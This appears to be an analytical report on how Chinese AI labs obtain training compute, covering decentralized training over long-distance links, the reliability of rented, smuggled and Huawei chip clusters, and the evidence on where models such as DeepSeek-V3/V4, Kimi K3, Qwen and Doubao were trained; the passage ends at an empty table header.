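Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long it would take to train DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters and needed about 235,000 steps, over the internet. If 32 bits per parameter were sent and received at every step over a 0.06 Gbps home connection, training would take 5,000 years. At 10 Gbps, each exchange would take 72 minutes and the whole run about 32 years.

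DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, lets sites exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, up to 500 in the original experiments, and then sends only the total change in its weights. If the sites also shorten each number from 32 bits to 4, the exchanges for the DeepSeek-V3 run would take about three days in total at 10 Gbps. This estimate assumes that DiLoCo works as well for a model of this size as it did for much smaller ones.

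The copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model learns less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing power by 1.5. If each doubling of the number of sites causes the same proportional loss, two sites would lose about 13% of their effective computing power. If Tencent's 15,000 B200s from the Japanese deal were split equally between two sites, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 98 days, compared with 86 days with all the chips in one cluster and 171 days with only half of them. For a lab that cannot find enough chips at one site, this would be a large gain in speed for a modest loss of efficiency.

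Google's experiments suggest the loss could be even smaller. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in April that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of only 2 to 5 Gbps. It used a newer form of DiLoCo, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026). The method divides the chips into groups, each with its own copy of the model. After every step, a group sends one of 24 pieces of its copy to a central program, which merges it with the matching pieces from other groups and returns the result while training continues. The central program does not wait for groups that are late or have failed. With eight groups, models of up to 9 billion parameters did about as well on tests as models trained in the usual way.

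Douillard and colleagues also mixed chip types in their experiments, which would be useful to a lab with Huawei chips in China and Blackwells abroad. The slowest groups were 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers then added another 10% of artificial variation without harming the model. But a Blackwell chip has about three times the peak speed of Huawei's 910C. The lab could compensate by putting more chips in the slower groups, but it would also have to make software from two manufacturers produce compatible results, which the researchers did not have to do because all their chips were Google's own.

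*DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) showed that a related method can pretrain a 107-billion-parameter model over a 1 Gbps network 357 times faster than ordinary synchronisation, with little loss of quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (October 2026) reported a less favourable result from an experiment on three different supercomputers. Communication took only 6% of the time, but the model ended with a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) of 34.7, clearly worse than the 28.2 from training on one site. The model was small, and sites dropped out during the run, which may explain part of the gap. Douillard and colleagues found that their method compares better with ordinary training as models and training runs get larger.

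All of these tests were much smaller than frontier training runs. The largest run that Douillard and colleagues describe in detail trained a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens. It took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, some 3,000 times less than 10^26. For a model as large as Kimi K3, one of the 24 pieces would be 117 billion parameters. If a step took 20 seconds, each group would need to send about 23 Gbps continuously, even at four bits per parameter. A big company could lease a line for that, but a small lab might have to exchange pieces less often and accept a worse model. According to Epoch AI, the largest models trained over the internet as of the end of 2025 had used about a thousand times less computing than the leading models, but it still judged frontier training over the internet technically feasible.

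Ordinary training methods, which keep the sites synchronized, need much better connections. *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap* (2026) finds in simulations that even distances of tens to hundreds of kilometres can leave chips waiting for data. *GeoPipe* (2025) says that lines between data centres have limited capacity and lose more data than lines inside them, and proposes a dedicated optical network as a remedy. *GeoTrain* (2026) uses simulation to compare two programs that decide how to divide a training run among three sites. Both programs used two sites when the delay was 10 milliseconds or less, but one used only a single site at longer delays. The delay between Beijing and Kuala Lumpur is close to 100 milliseconds, the longest that the simulation covered.

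A company that controls all its sites can build the connections between them if it has enough money. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how 23 sites on a 4,800 km fibre network could share one very large training run. A tenant in Johor can lease capacity on an undersea cable, but it cannot easily build a private network to China.

Reinforcement learning is easier to divide between countries. Epoch AI notes that the chips generating attempts at tasks can often use a version of the model that is two to five updates old. The start-up Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way, with attempts from more than 800 machines. A Chinese lab could update the parameters on rented Blackwells and generate the attempts at home on H20s, which suit that work. A new four-bit copy of a model the size of K3 would take 20 minutes to send at 10 Gbps, and the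 attempts are only text.

### What a tenant gives up

How much a tenant can change depends on the lease. A company that rents whole servers can usually install its own training software, but the owner chooses the network cards, switches and cabling, and sometimes the programs that manage them. This is a disadvantage for labs that gain speed by tailoring their software to the hardware. Tom's Hardware writes that large American cloud companies can do this with Rubin chips, while Chinese tenants will have less freedom to customise systems and may have to share capacity. It also cites industry insiders who told the Wall Street Journal that renting Blackwells had been costly and awkward. These problems are smaller at a site built for a single tenant.

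A tenant's engineers normally cannot replace a server's cables or chips themselves, so they depend on the owner's technicians when hardware fails. The engineers in the Malaysian case flew in to deliver data, but a company that has to send people abroad for every problem loses days each time. Because the customer in that case used a newly registered local company, it might also find it hard to enforce its rights without revealing its identity if the data centre broke the contract.

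Secrecy is harder to judge because the tenant's data and model can be encrypted on a disk or in transit, but must be decrypted for training. Someone who controls the servers could in principle copy the parameters, the data or the training code. Nvidia's recent chips have a mode meant to prevent this, but the customer verifies it with certificates that Nvidia issues, so a Chinese tenant would still have to trust a US company. Even without reading any files, the cluster's owner can see how many chips a job uses, how long it runs and how much power it draws, which is enough to estimate the size of the training run.

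A cloud provider that stole from its customers would soon lose them. Some labs' model parameters are also not worth stealing, because they are already public. Moonshot, for example, lets anyone download K3's parameters. Its unpublished data, training methods and unreleased models would be more valuable to a thief. Theft would do more harm to a company that keeps its models private.

The US government poses a different kind of risk, which choosing a site outside the United States only partly removes. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US investigators with a warrant can demand data that an American provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. This could include data on ByteDance's cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which Oracle runs. A British or Malaysian owner is less directly exposed to US law. Intelligence agencies can also try to secretly intercept traffic or break into a data centre's systems,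 whatever the owner's nationality.

No US agency is publicly known to have taken a model or its training data from a foreign cluster rented by a Chinese company. In April 2026, ChinaTalk complained that the US government had no adequate way to see what cloud companies' customers were doing, and called for rules requiring providers to identify their customers. This suggests that routine oversight was weak, but secret collection could still have taken place. Chips in China can also be spied on, but their owner can keep them off the internet and decide who enters the building.

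## How reliable rented clusters are compared with smuggled and Chinese chips

A training run on 10,000 chips is likely to stop between twice a day and once every few hours, whoever owns the chips. The time lost depends on how often parts fail and how quickly the operator can find the fault and bring in a spare server. The best rented Nvidia clusters come with spares, technicians and a manufacturer's warranty. Owners of smuggled chips get no help from Nvidia. Huawei supports its customers closely, but its chips have a weaker public record in long training runs.

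### Why one fault stops thousands of chips

If one chip, cable or switch fails during a training run, the rest of the cluster soon has to wait. The operator has to find the faulty server, replace it, load the last checkpoint and repeat the work done since then.

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta's report that hardware failed about every 2.78 hours while Meta trained Llama 3 on some 16,000 H100s. That is about one failure per 45,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a single chip would run for about five years before failing, but a cluster of 10,000 chips would have a failure about every 4.5 hours.

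A simple formula gives the share of time that a run loses:

share lost = (detection time + checkpoint interval ÷ 2 + restart time) × number of chips ÷ chip-hours between failures

The formula halves the checkpoint interval because a failure comes, on average, midway between two checkpoints. Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips has failures at Meta's rate, the software takes 10 minutes to detect a fault, the run saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and restarting takes 10 minutes. Each failure wastes 35 minutes (0.58 hours), and the run loses 13% of its time. A run that needs 90 days of productive time would take 103 days.

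This assumes a spare server is ready. If the run has to wait an hour for each repair, the loss rises to 35%. If repairs take a day, the next failure comes long before the first repair is finished, and the lab has to continue with fewer chips.

More frequent checkpoints reduce the repeated work, but saving them can interrupt training. Wan and colleagues measured a pause of about 13 seconds per checkpoint using a common method on a 256-billion-parameter model. The best interval is roughly the square root of twice the product of the pause and the time between failures, which is 11 minutes in this example. Pauses and repeated work would then take up about 4% of the time, compared with about 6% at 30-minute intervals.

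### ByteDance's record on 9,600 chips

ByteDance has published one of the most detailed records of long training runs. It used ByteRobust, its system for keeping runs going, to train a model with more than 70 billion parameters on 9,600 Nvidia Hopper chips for three months, and the run was productive for up to 97% of the time. Wan and colleagues also describe a one-month run on the same cluster, for a model with over 200 billion parameters that uses only some of them for each token. That run was productive for somewhat less of the time, partly because its code was newer and needed more changes.

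The paper lists 175 resolved incidents in the longer run, about one every 12 hours, and 125 in the shorter one, about one every 6 hours. If the longer run lost 3% of its time, each incident took up an average of 22 minutes. The true average may differ, because 97% was the best level the run reached and the list may leave out faults that cleared after a simple restart.

ByteRobust shortens every part of the delay. It checks the hardware every few seconds and detects a crashed network card within 30 seconds, whereas the standard training software waits about 10 minutes. It copies the model's state into the memory of other servers after every step, which slows training by less than 1%. It also keeps tested spare servers ready. ByteDance estimates that four spares are enough for a 1,024-server cluster in 99% of cases. When the system cannot identify the faulty server, it removes a whole group,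 typically eight servers of which only one or two are faulty, because a long search would leave thousands of chips idle.

Hardware caused only some of the stops. Across all 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's platform in three months, Wan and colleagues counted about 55,000 incidents:

| Incident | Share |
|---|---|
| Errors from CUDA, Nvidia's programming software | 36% |
| Overloaded general-purpose processors, or too little memory for them | 21% |
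| Engineers changing code or data | 17% |
| Jobs that hang without an error message | 10% |
| Faults in the network between servers | 3% |
| Other | 13% |

A CUDA error can come from a broken chip or a programming mistake, so the table does not show how often hardware alone failed. Most of the jobs were also much smaller than the two long runs. In those two runs, planned code changes and the removal of faulty code accounted for 18% and 36% of incidents, and these incidents would have happened on any cluster.

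The hardest faults to find are silent ones, in which a chip returns a wrong number without reporting an error. The other chips combine that number with their own results, so the mistake spreads through the model. Nvidia's diagnostic tool found only about 70% of these faults at ByteDance, and engineers once needed more than eight hours of tests to identify the faulty machines.

The 97% figure is evidence about ByteDance's engineering more than about any one way of getting chips, because the cluster's 80 GB Hopper chips could be H800s in China or rented H100s abroad. Companies also have more reason to publish successful runs than failed ones, so the typical Chinese lab probably loses more time than ByteDance did.

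### How widely rented clusters vary

Nobody has published a test comparing the same training job on rented, smuggled and Chinese chips. For rented clusters, the best independent evidence is *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025), a set of provider ratings by SemiAnalysis based on its own tests and interviews with more than 140 customers. The criteria include whether a provider detects faulty chips automatically, offers help around the clock and guarantees a level of uptime.

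SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud Reviews* covers 85 providers. It rates one Platinum, five Gold, 12 Silver, 19 Bronze and 22 "underperforming". SemiAnalysis could not properly test the other 26. Each test lasted about five days, so the ratings cannot measure how often a large cluster fails over several months. The ratings date from November 2025, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* announces a new round of tests.

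Oracle, which runs ByteDance's site in Johor, has a Gold rating. Most of the other known suppliers are harder to judge. Nanos and colleagues could not get access to Nscale, which rents chips to ByteDance in Norway, or to Megaspeed, whose main customer, they say, is Alibaba. They also could not test Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, because its AI cloud had not yet opened. A missing rating is not evidence of poor quality, since some of these companies sell whole sites to a few large customers and have little to offer a tester.

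The tests that did take place found large differences. In an update, *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026) describes a simulated hardware failure at Ori, a provider with chips in London and Dallas. Ori's system did not raise an alarm or replace a server in 18 hours. At the Malaysian site of Bitdeer, a Singaporean company, the testers ran some training jobs but did not have time to configure the fast links between chips.

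The same article estimates that in a pretraining run on 4,096 chips, failures and the measures against them would waste the equivalent of 6% of the chips' rent at a Gold provider, 11% at a large cloud company such as Oracle or Amazon, and 21% at a smaller Silver provider. These figures rest on assumptions informed by tests and interviews. At the Silver provider, a chip is assumed to fail every 15,000 hours instead of every 25,000, and staff are assumed to take an hour to notice the fault instead of 15 minutes. The Silver customer is also assumed to have less advanced recovery software, so the provider is responsible for only part of the difference.

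The table applies these failure rates, along with Meta's and ByteDance's, to a 10,000-chip cluster. It compares the 35-minute stop from the earlier example with ByteDance's average stop of about 22 minutes.

| Failure rate | Chip-hours between stops | Time between stops | Lost at 35 minutes per stop | Lost at 22 minutes per stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silver provider (assumed) | 15,000 | 1.5 hours | 39% | 24% |
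| Gold provider (assumed) | 25,000 | 2.5 hours | 23% | 15% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 45,000 | 4.5 hours | 13% | 8% |
| ByteDance, three-month run | About 120,000 | 12 hours | 5% | 3% |

The assumed rates look pessimistic compared with the records of Meta and ByteDance, but those companies have unusually good engineers, and each counts stops differently. Even with ByteDance's recovery times, a tenant at the assumed Silver provider would lose almost a quarter of its time. If it relied on the provider to notice faults, each stop could last 80 minutes, nearly as long as the 90 minutes between failures. Such a tenant would need its own monitoring software and a contract that guarantees spare servers. Top providers hold 2 to 6% of their servers in reserve, according to Nanos and colleagues, whereas Silver providers seldom guarantee a spare and often leave repairs to the server's manufacturer.

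Cluster quality matters much less for small jobs. When the article's example is changed to research jobs of 64 chips each, the loss is below 1% at every kind of provider. For inference on single servers, the loss is about 0.5% even at the weaker kind of provider. A Chinese lab could therefore run experiments or serve users on a mediocre rented cluster and save its best cluster for pretraining.

Newer hardware has made the choice of provider more important. Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems join 72 chips in one rack, and one faulty part can force the operator to take the whole rack offline. Nanos and colleagues report that replacing the panel of cables connecting the chips takes nine hours to several days. Some providers guarantee that a rack will work 99% of the time, others only 95%. The 6,000 GB300s that Tencent planned to rent in Indonesia would fill about 83 racks. Under a 95% guarantee,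 an average of four racks, or nearly 300 chips, could be out of service at any time.

### Repairing smuggled chips

Nvidia usually replaces chips that fail under warranty, which normally lasts three years, but it cannot legally do so for restricted chips in China. About a dozen small companies there now repair these chips, according to *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. One in Shenzhen repairs up to 500 AI chips a month and has a room for 256 servers where it can test them under realistic conditions. Another repairs up to 200 a month. They replace fans and other broken parts, and find faults in circuit boards and memory.

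Repairers and other industry sources say a chip generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, depending on use and maintenance. They also say failures have increased because some H100s and A100s in China have run around the clock for years. Nobody has published a measured failure rate for smuggled chips, and repair companies have a commercial interest in saying demand is strong.

If the estimate is right, a cluster of 10,000 smuggled chips would need 2,000 to 5,000 repairs a year, or about 170 to 420 a month. That would take up much of the larger Shenzhen company's capacity. At its price of $1,400 to $2,800 per repair, the repairs would cost $3 million to $14 million a year, which is small compared with the price of the chips.

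The waiting time is a bigger problem. If each repair takes two weeks and the other seven chips in the server sit idle until the broken one returns, between 6 and 15% of the cluster's 1,250 servers would be out of use at any time. A company could avoid most of this downtime by swapping in spare chips, but it would have to buy those on the grey market too. ByteDance's four spares per 1,024 servers are enough only because it can quickly replace the ones it uses.

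ChinaTalk notes that it is still unclear whether outside engineers can keep a large Nvidia cluster running. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without approved hardware, software and technical support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has an obvious reason to discourage smuggling, and repair shops exist because at least some owners find their chips worth fixing. But repairing a single H100 is easier than diagnosing a fault that appears only when thousands of chips work together.

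Smuggled Blackwells may be even harder to maintain. The first GB200 racks had a fault that made the links between chips lose contact over time, which Nvidia had to correct with new firmware, the software built into the hardware. Nanos and colleagues stress that the parts of a rack need exactly matching versions. An owner who bought from several dealers could easily have servers with different firmware and be unable to ask Nvidia for help. Mixing generations also slows the faster chips to the speed of the slower ones. Huxiu describes many Chinese data centres as full of old or scattered chips that cannot form a large cluster, even while AI labs are short of computing power.

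### Chinese chips since the R2 failure

Huawei can legally send engineers and spare parts to its Chinese customers, but in 2025 that was not enough for DeepSeek to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips. The Financial Times reported in August that officials had encouraged the company to use them. According to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025), which quotes the newspaper, DeepSeek had "persistent technical issues", switched to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* reports that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

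All the accounts of the failure come from the Financial Times, which relied on three unnamed sources. Huxiu's version lists unstable operation, software problems and slow communication between the chips. Frequent breakdowns would explain only the unstable operation, so the failure is weak evidence of how often Ascend chips break, though the cause made little difference to a lab with a model to release.

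Later work on Ascend chips went better. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a technical report on adapting the DeepSeek-V4 models, describes a job fine-tuning V4-Flash on 128 Ascend 910Cs that finished all 800 steps without skipping any or producing invalid numbers. This is good evidence that the software now works for a large current model, but weak evidence of reliability at scale. Even at the failure rate assumed for a Silver provider, 128 chips would run for nearly five days on average before a fault. The job probably took less time than that, because it processed at most 840 million tokens, some 18,000 times fewer than the 15 trillion in a typical pretraining run.

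Huxiu says DeepSeek itself achieved a larger success by post-training the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. It may have mistakenly credited DeepSeek with the work described in *SLAI T-Rex*, a paper whose title covers the whole V4 family. In either case, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have only a tenth as many failures as one of 10,000. Huawei has also pretrained its own Pangu models on thousands of Ascend chips, so long runs are possible, at least for the company that designed the hardware.

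*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a different kind of trouble in training V4, loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the model's prediction error. The spikes came back even after engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint. DeepSeek solved the problem by limiting extreme values inside the model and by changing when the model updates the part that chooses which parameters to use for each token. Loss spikes can occur on any manufacturer's chips, so they are not evidence for or against the reliability of Ascend chips.

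A large Ascend cluster also needs more chips to match an Nvidia cluster, which creates more chances for failure, and better software can only partly make up for this. Matching the peak speed of 10,000 B300s takes about 30,000 Ascend 910Cs. If both kinds of chip failed at Meta's rate, the Nvidia cluster would stop every 4.5 hours and the Huawei cluster every 1.5 hours. To lose no more time than the Nvidia cluster, Huawei's chips would have to fail a third as often, or its customers would have to recover from failures three times as fast. The gap is wider if the 910C reaches a smaller share of its peak speed than the B300 does, which is probably the case.

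## Which leading Chinese models were trained on rented foreign chips

ByteDance and Alibaba probably trained some of their leading language models on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Moonshot AI probably used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for Kimi K3, but it is unclear whether it rented them, and much of its other computing power came from Alibaba. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own chips, and the accounts that give a location for its later training also place that training in China. Most of the evidence for rental comes from unnamed people, who seldom say whether the rented chips were used for the final pretraining run or only for some of the related work.

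### From a lease to a trained model

A lab that rents 2,000 chips in Malaysia can use them to pretrain a model, run experiments, do reinforcement learning or answer users. Journalists and officials call most of this "training". Pretraining matters most for judging whether rental can replace owned chips, because it needs the largest single cluster. A lease proves only that the company had access to the chips. The most detailed public account of a training job on a rented foreign cluster is still Huang and Lin's story of the engineers from an unnamed company who flew to Malaysia with hard drives.

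A developer's technical report is usually the best evidence of the hardware, since its engineers know which chips they used. But a company that had broken a US rule, or feared a new one, would have good reason to leave the chips out. Financial filings are reliable about contracts, because false statements can bring legal penalties, but they rarely link a contract to a model. US officials may have intelligence that others lack, but they also have a policy to defend. Unnamed insiders can be right, but outsiders cannot check what they knew.

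The type of chip suggests where it is located. Nvidia made the H800 for China and could sell it there only until late 2023, so a cluster of H800s is probably in China and probably belongs to a Chinese company. H100s and Blackwells were never legal to ship there without a licence, so a lab that used them either worked abroad or had smuggled chips. The same was true of the H200 until the United States began to license it at the end of 2025.

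### Alibaba and ByteDance

In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which makes Doubao, were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres. The report, republished as The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, is the main source on both companies and cites two people with direct knowledge. The companies typically leased the data centres from non-Chinese owners. A data centre operator in Singapore called the region an obvious choice, because the most advanced models need the best chips and the arrangement was legal. Alibaba and ByteDance did not respond to the newspaper.

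The report is fairly good evidence that both companies trained large models abroad, but it does not specify a version of Qwen or Doubao, or which stage of training took place there. "Latest" referred to the models of autumn 2025, so the report is not evidence about those that followed in 2026.

The two people also said that offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. If they were right that the restriction caused the increase, this is consistent with rented chips being a substitute for owned ones. The H20 was never a good chip for pretraining, so the restriction may have acted indirectly, by forcing companies to serve users on chips they would otherwise have used for training. New data centres were also opening in Malaysia that year, and might have attracted Chinese customers even without the restriction.

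Later evidence is stronger on access to rented chips than on training with them. According to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*, Bloomberg saw documents describing how Alibaba uses Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company. Alibaba deals with Megaspeed through a shell company in Singapore, which belongs to a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns. The documents don't connect these chips to any version of Qwen.

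For ByteDance, a loan agreement confirms the 2,304 chips in Norway, and industry analysts have found evidence of a much larger site in Johor. A company with that many new chips abroad would be unlikely to pretrain its largest models on older ones at home. But the Financial Times noted that ByteDance and Alibaba also serve overseas customers from Southeast Asia, and a Johor cluster could be busy with that work for much of the year.

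ByteDance itself has published one relevant figure, for a video model. *Seaweed-7B* reports that training the model from scratch took 665,000 H100-hours, or about four weeks on 1,000 chips. Since US rules barred the H100 from China, the most natural explanation is that ByteDance trained the model abroad. It could also have used smuggled chips, or converted the hours of another chip into H100-hours. Even if it trained the model abroad, it may have owned the chips, because Chinese companies could buy H100s for their own data centres abroad until November 2023. The model is also small, with 7 billion parameters, so 1,000 linked chips were enough to train it.

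### Moonshot and Kimi K3

Moonshot trained K2, its flagship model of July 2025, on H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). The chips were probably in China, and Moonshot may have owned them or rented them from a Chinese cloud company. Moonshot designed the training program to work with varying numbers of servers, which suits a company unsure how many it will have. *Kimi K2* reports 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion training tokens, which implies about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3.

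Moonshot's K3 is the most disputed case. The company released it on 16 July 2026, and six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of obtaining banned chips. He wrote that it had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and "accessed GB300s in Thailand, likely to train its AI models" (Quartz, 2026). Acquiring the servers without a licence would probably have broken US rules, but renting GB300s in Thailand was generally legal at the time.

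Some news reports blurred the difference. Chiacu, summarising the post for Reuters, wrote that Moonshot had acquired the servers and used them in Thailand, which would mean Moonshot owned the Thai chips. The Chinese business magazine Caijing left out the word "likely" when it wrote that Kratsios had accused Moonshot of using a GB300 cluster in Thailand to train its models. Kratsios did not say in the quoted passage that K3's final run took place in Thailand.

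Moonshot did not immediately answer Reuters. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that a Chinese spokesperson told critics in the United States to respect the facts and stop smearing China's AI industry. China's foreign ministry also defended the industry in general terms. Neither the spokesperson nor the ministry addressed the Thai chips in the reported remarks.

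According to Bloomberg reporting carried by The Next Web, Kratsios had not coordinated his post with the Commerce Department, which runs the export controls. A BIS spokesperson told Schwartz of The Information that the agency was formally investigating whether companies like Moonshot were using advanced US chips. The investigation makes it less likely that the government considered the question settled when Kratsios posted.

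The allegation has some independent support. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Moonshot had trained K3 on Nvidia chips, including Blackwells. According to The Next Web, a person familiar with Moonshot also confirmed that it could get access to Blackwells through Southeast Asia, but did not specify whether it rented or bought them. The use of Blackwells is therefore better supported than their location, and both are better supported than the claim that Moonshot rented them.

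Technical descriptions of K3 add little evidence about the hardware used to train it. An independent summary of its 47-page technical report on Hugging Face describes code that Moonshot rewrote to use Tensor Cores, the parts of an Nvidia chip that multiply large tables of numbers. This fits with training on Nvidia hardware, which nobody seriously disputes. Both Hopper and Blackwell chips have Tensor Cores, so their use does not help identify the chip generation or the data centre.

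The other candidate for K3's training is a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that Moonshot obtained through Alibaba's cloud. The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, writes that Moonshot trained K3 on this cluster. Several sources said the chips were H200s. Alibaba denied supplying H200s, but it did not deny the arrangement and would not say which chips it had supplied. The cluster made up a substantial part of Moonshot's computing power, so it would be an obvious place for the final run.

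The chips' location is also unclear. If they are Alibaba's own chips in China, Moonshot is renting from a Chinese owner, and K3 is at least partly a product of Chinese-owned chips. But Chinese cloud companies have sometimes rented foreign chips abroad and leased them to customers in China. If the 20,000 chips are H200s, licensed imports are unlikely to explain them all, because large Chinese internet companies had each received only about 10,000 by November 2026, months after K3's release.

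Either the Alibaba chips or the Blackwells in Southeast Asia could have been enough to pretrain K3, by a rough calculation. K3 has about 104 billion active parameters, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, in the newsletter codepointer. If Moonshot used 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as for K2, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H200s could finish that in 27 days, and about 2,400 GB300s, a cluster not much bigger than INF Tech's, could do it in 90 days. Moonshot would have needed the Blackwells only if the Alibaba chips were much slower than H200s. With 20,000 H20s, for example, the same run would take six months.

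Moonshot could also have used both, pretraining K3 on Alibaba's chips and doing the reinforcement learning on Blackwells, or the reverse. Each arrangement would fit what the unnamed sources said, but only pretraining on rented Blackwells would make K3 a clear case of rented foreign chips replacing owned ones.

Moonshot allegedly rented 32 servers with B300s inside China, but the contract dates from August 2026, after K3's release, so those servers cannot have trained it. Stan writes that the servers were in Qingyang, a computing hub in western China, and belonged to a Beijing company that describes itself as a drone distributor. That company had bought them from a business that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. After Bloomberg asked for comment, the financing records no longer mentioned Moonshot. If the documents were accurate,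 this was also a rental, but of chips that someone had probably smuggled into China.

### Tencent, MiniMax, Zhipu and StepFun

The evidence on Tencent consists of leases. The company signed a lease for 15,000 B200s through a Japanese company in December 2025, and its executives said new capacity would go first to training larger models. A Tencent model released in the second half of 2026 could well have used those chips. This is an inference from the company's plans, and it gives no reason to think that any particular version of Hunyuan, Tencent's family of models, was trained on a foreign cluster.

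MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, wrote in its 2025 technical report on the M1 model that the reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of about $535,000. This does not prove that MiniMax rented the chips, since DeepSeek also valued V3's training at a rental price although it used its own. The use of H800s suggests that the training took place in China. The $535,000 also covers only the reinforcement learning, not MiniMax's earlier pretraining of the model.

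Zhipu, a Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, had more reason than most to avoid foreign clouds. In January 2025 the US government put it on the Entity List, whose members need a licence to receive US technology. According to Caijing, a company on the list that rents controlled chips abroad without a licence could face US penalties even before the new rule of November 2026. In January 2026 Zhipu said it had trained GLM-Image, a model that generates images, entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. GLM-Image is far smaller than Zhipu's leading language models, so its training is weak evidence of how they were trained.

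In its 2025 technical report, StepFun, another Shanghai company, compared the cost of running its Step-3 model on several Nvidia chips and on Huawei's Ascend 910B. The comparison concerns inference, and a model that runs well on a Huawei chip may have been trained on a different one.

Zhipu and MiniMax both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Hong Kong listing documents describe a company's largest suppliers, often without naming them, and can show how much the company pays for computing. But one cloud company can supply chips in both China and Malaysia, so a large payment to it doesn't show where a model was trained.

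### DeepSeek

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented case. DeepSeek put the cost of the training run at $5.576 million, according to Huxiu. At $2 per chip-hour, that buys about 2.8 million chip-hours, or 57 days on its 2,048 H800s. A run of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in that time would have used about a third of the chips' peak speed, which is normal, so the figures are consistent. They exclude earlier experiments, however, and so cannot be used to estimate how many chips DeepSeek needed to develop V3.

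People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that DeepSeek had built a sizeable cluster of Nvidia chips before the US bans took effect, and that it trained its models in China. DeepSeek therefore did not need to rent foreign chips to train V3 and, as far as the evidence shows, did not need smuggled ones either. But V3 depended on chips that a company founded later could not have bought legally.

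Huxiu quotes DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024, before V3, that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on high-end chips. A lab with enough money could have leased chips abroad, so DeepSeek probably trained in China by choice as well as necessity. Neither Huxiu nor the Financial Times reports a public explanation from the company. DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei, which had engineers at DeepSeek's Hangzhou headquarters. In August 2025, DeepSeek said it had designed the 8-bit number format of its V3.1 model for a coming generation of Chinese chips.

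DeepSeek-V4, released on 24 April 2026, is much harder to classify. Nvidia called The Information's December 2025 report of smuggled chips far-fetched. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment at the time, according to The Straits Times. In February 2026, according to Chiacu's later account, a senior Trump administration official said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Nvidia's most advanced chip. The official probably meant a Blackwell chip and V4, which was then two months from release.

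The two claims support each other only if they come from separate sources. The official may have had intelligence, but may also have been repeating earlier press reports. Neither claim, as reported, distinguishes pretraining from later stages of training.

When DeepSeek released V4, it said a shortage of high-end computing limited how many users it could serve with V4-Pro, the larger version. This is compatible with either account, since a lab with several thousand smuggled Blackwells could still be short of chips for inference. DeepSeek had earlier failed to train R2 on Huawei chips, so it probably still used Nvidia hardware for most of V4's training. That hardware could have been its old H800s, smuggled Blackwells or both. In each case, DeepSeek would have owned the chips and kept them in China, so V4 would be an example of training without foreign rental.

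### Models trained on Chinese chips

Huawei has the strongest claim to have pretrained a large language model without Nvidia chips. Its 2025 report on Pangu Ultra describes training a model of 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, with 8,192 Ascend chips. The model uses all its parameters for every token, so its pretraining took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times as much as DeepSeek-V3's. Huawei was advertising its own hardware, but it published the model's size, the amount of data and the number of chips, so its claim is more specific than most.

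Huawei's own staff designed the chips, so Pangu Ultra is weak evidence that an outside lab could have done the same. Pangu used more computing than V3 but did not become better known, and developers outside China adopted DeepSeek's models far more widely.

Most Chinese labs still preferred Nvidia chips for training in late 2026. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the news agency AFP that Chinese companies were still training on cutting-edge Nvidia chips. The AFP article, carried by The Straits Times, adds that the chips may be smuggled into China or located in data centres abroad. Domestic clusters were also growing. Caijing reports that the supercomputer maker Sugon put a system with 100,000 Chinese AI chips into operation in July 2026. Such a system would be large enough for frontier pretraining if its chips and software worked well together.

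### The evidence model by model

The table lists the cases in order of release. A dash marks a detail missing from the sources above. "Rented" means that the developer rented the chips, whoever owned them.

| Model and developer | Release | Hardware | Place | Owned or rented | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
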